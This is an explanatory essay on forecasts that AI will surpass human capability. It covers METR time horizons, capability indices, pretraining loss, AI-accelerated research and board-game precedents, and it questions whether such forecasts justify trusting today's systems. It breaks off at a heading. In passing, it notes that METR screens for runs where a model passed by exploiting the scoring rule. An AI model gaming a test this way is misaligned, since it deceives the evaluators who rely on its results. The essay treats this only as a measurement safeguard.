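# Is AI on a path to surpass human capability, and should that forecast affect what we deploy today?

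## What the claim says and which decisions it is used for

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that otherwise requires human thought, such as translating a letter, writing a program or deciding whether an application meets the rules. Researchers measure its progress mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and scores have risen with each new generation of models. Many people who build or study these models expect progress to continue until AI surpasses people at most or all intellectual work. Some conclude from this forecast that AI should already be given real responsibility.

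The claim combines a forecast that AI will surpass human capability with advice about what to deploy today, and a reader can accept one and reject the other. The AI industry largely accepts the forecast. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, told a Harvard audience in October 2026 that the field has a "silent consensus" that AI will surpass human intelligence and take growing control of companies and governments. He urged the audience to reject it. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes his explanation: "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable."

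People usually give this advice in a milder form. Stanford's business school published a set of tips from the management scholar Ethan Mollick that includes "Assume this is the worst AI you will ever use" (Stanford GSB, 2024). This is a sound warning against dismissing the technology because of today's flaws. Taken literally, though, it also means that today's system is worse than any you will use later, which is a poor reason to rely on it now.

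### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the reasoning from the trend to the advice goes like this:

1. Over successive models, AI capability has risen along a regular curve.
2. The curve will continue.
3. If it continues, it will pass human performance.
4. Therefore people may trust AI systems with real work now.

Capability here means what a system can do at least some of the time under good conditions. Trust means acting on a system's output, or letting the system act, without checking each case. The curve may plot benchmark scores or time horizons, the length of task (in human working time) that a system can probably complete. Steps 1 to 3 extrapolate from the curve that fits the past. People disagree about whether this curve will hold, but demographers and engineers routinely make the same kind of inference.

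Step 4 does not follow, even if the first three steps are all true. They concern systems that do not exist yet, and step 4 concerns one that does. Worse, step 3 says that the curve *will* pass human performance, which implies that on the task at issue it has not done so yet. To get from there to trust, the argument needs a further premise, something like this:

> If later systems will outperform people at a task, the system available now is already reliable enough at that task to go unchecked.

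Hardly anyone would endorse the claim in so blunt a form. People who favour early deployment (putting a system to work where its outputs or actions affect others) make subtler versions of it, and much of the dispute is about whether any of those is correct.

*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a paper on when an AI system is justified in relying on a piece of evidence, describes a case with the same kind of gap. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, helps a woman called Oma renew her passport. It checks her draft and records that the draft is ready. Oma then edits a required field. The recorded result is still true of the old draft, but it cannot justify sending the new one. The forecast argument also applies evidence about one version to another, and it has less evidence to apply, because the later model has not yet passed any test. The comparison is a little harsh. Successive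 models from one company have a lot in common, so a later model's success could be some evidence about its predecessor. The missing premise would have to establish how much.

A similar but much better argument relies on demonstrated performance. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, describes the view of Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, and others that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational. Proponents say, for example, that people should drive far less once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. This argument doesn't need a forecast of AI progress, because accident statistics are evidence of reliability, meaning results from the system itself, on the task and in the conditions for which it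 is meant. The problem arises when people drop that condition and argue for handing over control before the evidence exists.

Amodei disputes how that report presents his views. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Castro distinguishes the question of whether machines should govern people from the question of whether people should let machines do more work and make more decisions on their own. The four-step argument mainly concerns the second question. Even there, the fact that AI outperforms people at a task may not be enough reason to give it control of that task. Mills also quotes Amodei as saying that there will be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", including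 some where humans make worse decisions than AI.

### Capability and reliability

Suppose a system solves a hard mathematics problem in half of its attempts. This is impressive, since most people could not solve the problem however many times they tried. Its practical value depends on whether anyone can tell the right answers from the wrong ones. If a computer can check each answer, failures only take up time, and ten independent attempts will include at least one success 99.9% of the time, because the chance that all ten fail is 1 in 1,024. If nobody can check, the user has a 50% chance of getting a wrong answer. And if a job consists of ten such steps, each depending on the one before, the same system will complete it without an error about once in a thousand runs.

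Reliability is how consistently and predictably a system does a task in the conditions of actual use, and how bad its failures are. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow from aviation and nuclear engineering to divide it into four parts:

- consistency: the system gives the same result when it repeats a task
- robustness: it holds up when a tool fails or someone words the request differently
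- predictability: its stated confidence shows when it is likely to be wrong
- safety: its failures do limited harm

An average success rate misses most of this. Suppose two systems are each wrong in 5% of cases. One is always wrong on the same recognisable sort of case, so a person can take those over. The other is wrong at random, so nobody knows which cases to check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat reliability as independent of capability. A very capable system can be erratic, while one as limited as a pocket calculator can be dependable within its range. This distinction is conceptual, and only measurement can show whether reliability and capability in fact rise together as models improve.

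The phrase "in the conditions of actual use" also matters because even a capability score depends on the set-up used in the test. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system must work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar environments. It scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). An organisation that buys such a model gets whichever set-up its supplier has built. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a programme of benchmarks but still calls it "absolutely critical" to test a system on the workflows where it will be used.

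### What "human-level" can mean

Step 3 also has a weakness, because the term "human performance" is imprecise. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people in all areas. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* reports that Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, said in 2026 that AGI was two to three years away. The two may not disagree about any fact, because Hassabis meant human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, while Huang, as the AGI Society points out, specified no definition or test.

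The claim's meaning depends on which humans AI is compared with. The "Levels of AGI" scale, which *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces, compares systems with skilled adults: "competent" means at least the 50th percentile, "expert" the 90th and "virtuoso" the 99th, while a superhuman system outperforms everybody. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as its standard. Burnell and colleagues prefer a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. These standards are very different. Most adults would have little idea how to rule on a disability claim, so outperforming the median adult is little reason to use a system for that task, and outperforming a trained caseworker is a much stronger one.

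The claim also needs to specify which tasks it covers. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, notes that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) were general but barely articulate. Level and breadth are therefore separate scales. Burnell and colleagues divide breadth into ten mental faculties, from perception to social cognition. A system could score at the 99th percentile on nine of these and below the median on the tenth, and they expect a serious weakness in even one to make a system fail at some real-world tasks. "Superhuman" is clear only when applied to a specific task, where it means better than the best human experts at that task.

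AI Impacts (2014), a research group that studies AI forecasts, lists cost and availability among the things that "human-level" leaves unspecified. Its *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* adds that a machine that matches a person at any cost could plausibly come years before one that does so at a human wage, though people often imagine the two arriving together.

These choices shift the date when AI is judged to surpass people by years. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab used scores on technical and scientific benchmarks to place AI models and groups of people on the same difficulty scale, then identified when the leading models passed each group. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey that used a far broader test, asking when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

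| Standard | Tasks | Crossing date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | Technical benchmarks | Late 2022 | General-Purpose AI Policy Lab |
| Skilled generalist | Technical benchmarks | Early 2024 | same |
| Expert in the field | Technical benchmarks | 2025 | same |
| Top performer | Technical benchmarks | October 2027 (forecast) | same |
| Human-level cognition | Broad range of abilities | 2028 to 2029 (forecast) | Hassabis, in Kanchwala |
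| Human workers, at lower cost | Every task | 2047 (50% chance, 2023 survey) | *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* |

The month in each of these dates deserves little weight. Most of the Policy Lab's human groups are based on two to four scores each. On one mathematics benchmark, the "skilled generalist" is a single doctoral student and the "top performer" is one three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad. When the lab added common-sense tests, which are easy for people and had been hard for models, the average person ranked above the experts. The lab's 2027 date is a straight-line projection from data in which the strongest model was GPT-5, which newer models have long since surpassed. The lab also warns that expert-level scores do not mean a model can replace experts in their jobs.

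The wording of the question alone can shift a forecast by decades. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) surveyed 352 researchers about when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and about when labour would be fully automated. The two ideas are similar, but the researchers put full automation much later, with a 50% chance only after 122 years. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast for machines better at every task moved 13 years earlier, while the one for full automation moved 48 years earlier.

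### What people do with the forecast today

A forecast can prompt people to trust a system, but the other decisions it can prompt require much less of today's system.

A company can design its products for later models and still test current ones. In Anthropic's *Q&A*, two technical leaders at Ramp, a financial software company, explain why they refuse to build for today's model. If models stopped improving, Ramp would have wasted some engineering work, but its customers would not necessarily be harmed. Rahul Sengottuvelu, Ramp's chief technology officer, also describes trying a new model on code for internal testing, outside the product, because Ramp could verify the results there.

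Employers can also base staffing decisions on what they expect later models to do. Davenport and Srinivasan (2026), in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI’s Potential*, report from a December 2025 survey of over 1,000 executives that companies are cutting jobs in anticipation of what AI might soon do. According to Tom's Hardware, the vast majority of the changes that firms made because of AI were based on its expected potential, not on existing evidence of improvement. Such cuts can leave a firm relying on unchecked AI output without having decided to, because the people who would have checked it have left.

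The same rising curve can also justify caution. Governments and companies can prepare safeguards, such as monitoring or routes of appeal, and restrict what AI may do or how capable it may become. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, proposes shared safety standards and argues for limits on how capable superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. Such precautions can make sense before anyone has established that the harm will occur, if the forecast is likely enough to justify accepting their drawbacks. Deciding whether to trust today's system is different, because the system can be too unreliable to leave unsupervised even if the forecast is entirely correct.

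### A benefits office

An invented example helps distinguish these uses. A public office decides 100,000 benefit claims a year, and its staff get 4% (4,000) wrong. A supplier offers an AI system that appears so far to get 5% (5,000) wrong. Last year's version got 10% wrong. If the error rate keeps halving every year, the system will match the staff in about four months and reach 2.5% in a year.

The totals don't show how serious the errors are, whom they affect, or how consistent the decisions are. An error may be a small overpayment, or it may leave a family entitled to help unable to pay its rent. The system's 5,000 mistakes may affect different people from the staff's mistakes, perhaps everyone whose papers come from abroad. The system may also approve a claim on Monday and refuse an identical one on Tuesday. Rabanser and colleagues remark that this sort of inconsistency reduces users'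 trust.

The office could trust the system to decide claims from next week and accept about 1,000 extra wrong decisions a year as long as the system stays as it is. It could keep its caseworkers and rebuild its forms and records to work with a later version, or it could stop replacing caseworkers who retire. It could enlarge its appeals team and start logging every decision in a form auditors can read. Or it could bar any AI system from refusing a claim without a caseworker's signature.

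## The case that current trends lead past human performance

Since 2019, the length of the tasks that successive AI models can complete has grown roughly exponentially, and the growth has recently sped up. People who extrapolate from this trend don't claim to know which invention will produce the next model. They argue that the trend has already continued through one change of method, from models that answered at once to models that reason at length first, and that it shows no sign of levelling off. They see nothing in the trend to suggest it will stop at human performance, so they think anyone who expects it to stop there needs to give a reason. They also argue that progress could speed up further because AI now does part of the research that produces better AI.

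### How METR measures a time horizon

Much of this case rests on the work of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An ordinary benchmark stops being informative once models get nearly everything right, and its percentages can't be joined to those of a harder successor. METR gets around this by measuring every task in the time a human expert needs for it, which puts a one-minute task and a ten-hour task on the same scale. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

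1. **Time the experts.** METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.
2. **Run the AI.** METR connects the model to software that gives it tools, tunes this set-up on a small group of practice tasks, and then lets the model try each of the main tasks six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the model got its pass by exploiting the scoring rule.
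3. **Fit a curve.** Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the chance of success against the logarithm of task length.
4. **Read off the horizon.** The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted curve crosses 50%.
5. **Plot it by release date.** On a logarithmic axis a steady doubling forms a straight line, and the slope of the line gives the doubling time.

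The curve in the third step has a simple form. If t is the time an expert needs and h is the model's 50% horizon, then:

> chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

The number b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With b = 1 and a horizon of two hours, the model has an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task, 67% for a one-hour task, 50% for a two-hour task and 20% for an eight-hour task.

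A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take a human expert, not how long the model can work alone. On tasks that it completes, the AI is typically several times faster than the human. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks varies widely. METR looked at how GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, did on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

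METR also publishes an 80% horizon, and finds that it grows at about the same pace. It does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short, but it expects a similar trend at that level.

### From a working week to a working year

In March 2025, METR found that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its January 2026 revision, *Time Horizon 1.1*, used more tasks and put the doubling time at about 4.3 months (131 days) for models released since 2023. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues lowered the estimate to about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

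These three figures measure different quantities. When METR started the trend line in 2019, as it had originally, the revised tasks still gave a doubling time of seven months. For the period since 2023, the old tasks gave about 5.4 months and the revised tasks gave 4.3. Both sets of tasks show growth speeding up, but the size of the increase depends on the tasks and on where the line begins.

METR's estimate of the doubling time is more robust than its estimates of the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though a systematic error in the timings could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR also leaves failed human attempts out of its timings, and counting them would raise the AI horizons by 28% to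 47%.

Suppose the best model now has a horizon of 40 hours, one working week. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Nine months of growth from 12 hours leads to 29 hours if the horizon doubles every seven months and 68 hours if it doubles every 3.6 months, so the round figure of 40 hours is consistent with these estimates.

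A full-time working year is about 2,000 hours, or 50 working weeks, so the horizon has to double about 5.6 times to grow from a week to a year.

| Doubling time | Time from 40 hours to 2,000 hours | Date, counting from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | about 39 months | early 2030 |
| 4.3 months | about 24 months | late 2028 |
| 3.6 months | about 20 months | mid-2028 |

Because growth is exponential, an error in the starting point changes the forecast date only slightly. If the true horizon today is 20 hours, AI reaches a working-year horizon one doubling later, a delay of four to seven months. An error of 2.3 times, the size that ErnestScribbler considered, would shift the date by four to eight months. Requiring a success rate above 50% also adds little delay. With b = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so it reaches any given length two doublings later, which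 takes seven months at the fast pace and 14 at the slow one. This is why people who extrapolate are rarely troubled by complaints that a particular horizon is too high. To move the date by a decade, a critic has to show that doublings will take longer.

An AI with a 2,000-hour horizon would have even odds of finishing a well-specified software task that would take a person a year. METR advises thinking of that person as a new hire or freelancer who is skilled but unfamiliar with the project. The AI would probably finish much sooner, which is well beyond what one expert can deliver in the same time. It is not yet "superhuman" in the strict sense of being better than the best experts at the task, because the horizon measures whether the work passes and not how good it is.

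The tasks are mainly in software, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. But a field whose horizon is a thousand times shorter is only ten doublings behind. If it improves as quickly as software does, it will reach software's current level in three years at the fast pace and just under six at the slow one. METR's follow-up work found similar exponential trends in other domains, at different levels, which gives some support to the assumption that other fields will improve as quickly.

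One objection is that exponential growth always ends, and the current trend may be the early part of an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential. METR replies that its data show no slowing, and that without any slowing, small changes in the data greatly change where a fitted S-shaped curve puts the ceiling. On the data up to March 2025, an exponential also fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. There may still be a ceiling, but the data give no reason to place it just below human performance.

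### Evidence from other measures

A single chart could mislead, especially one that relies on a particular collection of software tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, builds a broader measure called the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* why a combined scale is needed. A very bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0% on a hard test, so no single benchmark can track progress for long.

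Stitching works because some models have taken more than one test. Suppose an old model took only an easy test, a new model took only a hard one, and a third model took both. The third model's scores show how much harder the hard test is, which lets us compare the old and new models. The statistical method assigns each model an ability and each test a difficulty, using the values that best reproduce all the scores. As with METR's horizon, an S-shaped curve links ability to success.

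Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress was speeding up on four measures. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each record and checked how well each curve predicted the later part. Progress had accelerated on three measures: the ECI, METR's horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Two separate straight lines described these best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a set of machine-learning puzzles that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before the change. Epoch AI also cautions that programming and mathematics dominate the three accelerating measures, and that computers can easily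 check answers in both.

The index has kept climbing since. It is scaled so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166. The best public models therefore gained 20 points in about 14 months and then 16 in about 13, which is roughly the same pace, with no further acceleration. The comparison is crude because it uses only three models, and scores shift slightly as results come in. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 in Lee's analysis and 166 in the October newsletter of *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

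#### FrontierMath

Scores rose more sharply on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of difficult mathematics. When Tier 4, the hardest part, launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5% on it. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had been able to solve, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

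Steady progress can produce a jump from 5% to 97.6% on FrontierMath in 14 months. On an S-shaped curve, if a model gains the same amount of ability every month, its score barely rises while the problems are far too hard, climbs quickly through the middle of the range, and slows again near the top. So the jump is weak evidence that progress has accelerated. The case that AI will pass human performance depends more on how quickly a test can go from nearly impossible to nearly finished, and the FrontierMath result is strong evidence that this can happen in little over a year.

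#### Pretraining loss

Both the ECI and the time horizon depend on which tasks are chosen, and developers can train for the kinds of task that benchmarks contain. Pretraining loss is less affected by these problems. During pretraining, before a language model learns to act as an assistant, it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. The loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. Perplexity converts the loss into a number of equally likely options. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4.

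Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks that log-perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts data, tracks what matters most. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that most techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data. With the essay, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training.

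*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed these figures for METR. Until February 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability that a typical model gave to the correct next piece of text used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%. Standard scaling laws, the formulas that relate loss to the computing power used in training, would have suggested a slowdown.

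*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) also includes a loss curve for Anthropic's models, and it too falls over time. This supports extrapolating current trends, because the curve measures a different stage of training and doesn't rely on an exam. Kaplan points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Loss is therefore a cleaner check on the other measures, but an incomplete one, because it misses whatever models gain in that later stage.

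The sudden bend in OpenAI's line may have a more ordinary explanation, however. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) points to reports that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. On this account, OpenAI fixed the problem around March 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing power it already had. The steep stretch would then reflect OpenAI catching up, and the line should flatten once the backlog is gone. Data from a few more models would help test this explanation.

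The ECI shows no such bend, which also needs explaining. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a hypothesis METR put forward on 5 December that models differ in how well they turn additional output into better answers. If so, a model that predicts better need not score better by the same amount. For now, the loss data are much stronger evidence that progress is continuing than that it has become seven times faster.

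### AI that speeds up AI research

People produced the trend measured so far by hiring more researchers and buying more computers. According to the compounding argument, AI now contributes to its own improvement, because better AI speeds up the research that leads to still better AI. If this is right, progress will be faster than the straight line on the logarithmic chart implies.

There is direct evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reading internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October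 2025, though it said a multiple nearer 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%.

The public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that someone who saw only the public models could argue that capability jumped once in 2026 and the pace otherwise stayed the same, but that the unreleased models make that view untenable.

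Most of the remaining evidence is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions. Anthropic said the information could help other developers speed up, which is plausible. METR took no payment for the work, but outsiders must still rely on its word for the stronger half of the case. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

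#### Cotra's inference

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) draws a much more striking conclusion from the assessment, reasoning that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material.

Cotra starts from the premise that capability grows from two sources, more computing power for training and better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, better methods must supply all of the acceleration. Suppose each source used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles from two units to four and computing power still contributes one, methods must contribute three, so they have to improve three times as fast as before. If computing power used to contribute only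 half as much as methods, methods have to improve 2.5 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty, she uses a range of two to three times.

The next step concerns what it takes to find better methods. Researchers need time, and they need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple economic model, known as Cobb-Douglas, in which the two inputs matter equally:

> rate of discovery = √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

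If computing power stays on its old path, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times. She adds that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping the same pace takes still more labour after several months. Her final estimate is about ten times, with substantial uncertainty in both directions. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. She compares it to giving every researcher ten days of work for each calendar day, which hiring could not achieve.

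Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 each engineer was contributing eight times as much code a day as before, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. This fits an implication of Cotra's model, that output per person can increase greatly while the pace of progress increases much less.

The weak point in the inference is that squaring magnifies any uncertainty in the first number. If Anthropic is progressing 1.3 times as fast as before, the low end of METR's range, the same steps show that research labour need only have become two to three times as productive, compared with 16 to 25 times at the high end, where progress is three times as fast. Neither result includes a correction for ideas becoming harder to find. Ten times is a reasonable central guess on these assumptions, but the same evidence is also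 compatible with a fairly ordinary productivity gain.

Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Each improvement in AI makes researchers more productive, but each further improvement is harder to find, and the square root in the formula means that doubling the rate of discovery again would take another fourfold increase in labour. Progress keeps accelerating if the productivity gains outweigh these obstacles; otherwise it settles at a faster but steady rate, or slows again. Mowshowitz reports that METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of them, so the public cannot check this finding, on which the forecast of superintelligence within a year depends.

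At the current doubling time, AI's task horizon reaches a working year in 2028, even without further acceleration.

### How machines passed people at chess and Go

Chess and Go are the best-known cases in which machines have already passed through the full range of human skill. In chess this took decades. Mac Hack, an MIT program, entered human tournaments in 1967 and played at an amateur level. In February 1996 IBM's Deep Blue lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 4 to 2, and in May 1997 an improved version beat him 3½ to 2½.

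Progress in Go was much faster at the end. For years the best programs had played no better than strong amateurs. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a system from Google DeepMind that combined neural networks with search, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5 to 0. Five months later it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4 to 1, and in May 2017 it beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3 to 0. Later that year DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by playing against itself. It won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee.

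In these histories, machines did not slow down as they approached the best humans or stop improving after passing them, which supports the extrapolators on one important point. But Deep Blue lost its 1996 match against the world champion and did not win until 1997, even though a prediction in 1996 that computers would soon beat him was correct.

Wins at board games are much weaker evidence of general ability, because progress in Go does not bring a machine closer to writing a contract. A board game has fixed rules, a position both players can see in full and an undisputed result, so a program can play millions of games against itself and learn from every one. Deep Blue could only play chess. DeepMind's later AlphaZero used one method to master chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but it needed a separately trained network for each.

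Unlike a chess program, a single general-purpose model today can write a contract, debug a program and prove a theorem. That breadth makes the trends in this section stronger evidence than progress in chess was. But in mathematics and programming, as in board games, a computer can often check the result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR found models weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding.

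Go also shows that a system can be superhuman in ordinary play and still have serious weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go systems. Their program was poor at ordinary Go, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings by steering it into positions it misjudged. Human experts could then learn the method and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

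## The case against extrapolating those trends

Critics of extrapolation mostly accept that AI has improved quickly. They doubt the measurements behind the trend, doubt that the measured tasks resemble paid work, or expect growth to run into a limit. Most of these objections, if correct, only change when AI surpasses people. A few are reasons to think it might never surpass them at some tasks.

### Problems with the time horizon

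On 8 May 2026, when METR published a result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned on its chart that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. To locate a 50% horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. Its hardest tasks took people about 30 hours, and only 31 of the 228 tasks in its January 2026 revision took eight hours or more. Once a model solves many of those, METR has few tasks left that the model usually fails.

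METR's February estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon had a confidence interval of about 5 to 66 hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Timothy B. Lee (2026) quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20. In March, METR (2026) reported that it had also fixed a statistical mistake, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The current estimate for Opus 4.6, 12 hours, is still twice that for GPT-5.2, which came out two months earlier, but Lee points out that the numbers are too noisy to show whether progress sped up.

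The May warning predates METR's November update, which added much longer tasks. But Newsroom America describes the new tasks as ones that METR *estimates* would take people far longer. Timing people on them would be expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and METR typically collects about four attempts per task. Many programmers would also have to quit their jobs to take part. The times for the longest tasks, which matter most to a forecast, therefore probably rely heavily on estimates.

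All this probably shifts the crossing date by only months, since the doubling time held steady in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis even where the horizons did not. One possible bias remains untested because METR has not released the data needed to test it. The programmers timed on the harder tasks may have been stronger than those timed on the easier ones. If so, an ordinary expert would need longer for the harder tasks than METR assumes, which means the true horizon has grown faster than the chart shows and the crossing date would be earlier.

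#### Whether a doubling always means the same thing

METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight-line relationship with a flexible curve, *f*, and let the data choose its shape:

> log-odds of success = model's ability − β × f(log₂ of human time)

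The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure, and β is a constant. METR's version is the special case in which *f* is a straight line.

The fitted curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A half-hour task in METR's collection is therefore barely harder for an AI than a two-minute one. A model needed little extra ability to get from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, but far more to get from 30 minutes to five hours. Both jumps are tenfold and look identical on METR's chart. On tasks left out of the fitting, the flexible version predicted success better than the straight-line version on all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's measures.

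They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and for the strongest models the two versions nearly coincide. But the straight line may not continue for tasks of 100 or 1,000 hours. If *f* goes flat again beyond 30 hours, the horizon could jump from a working week to a working year with little improvement in the models. If *f* gets steeper, models could keep improving while the horizon hardly moves. Such a change in slope could make the date earlier or later by much more than timing errors do.

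The same analysis also lends some support to extrapolation. Nguyen and Fithian plotted the ability that their method assigned to each leading model, without converting it to hours. After rescaling, these abilities matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be an exact match). METR's line is therefore probably a good record of how quickly models have improved at these tasks, even if "40 hours" is a doubtful label for a point on it.

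Outside software, the time horizon may not be a useful measure of AI progress. The previous section's argument that a field a thousand times behind is only ten doublings behind depends on longer tasks being harder for AI in that field too. Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies that found only a weak link between how long tasks take people and how well AI does on them, one by METR on understanding videos and one by Mertens and colleagues on a broad range of paid work. AI may still be improving quickly in such fields, but counting doublings of the time horizon is a poor way to predict when it will catch up.

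### What benchmark tasks leave out

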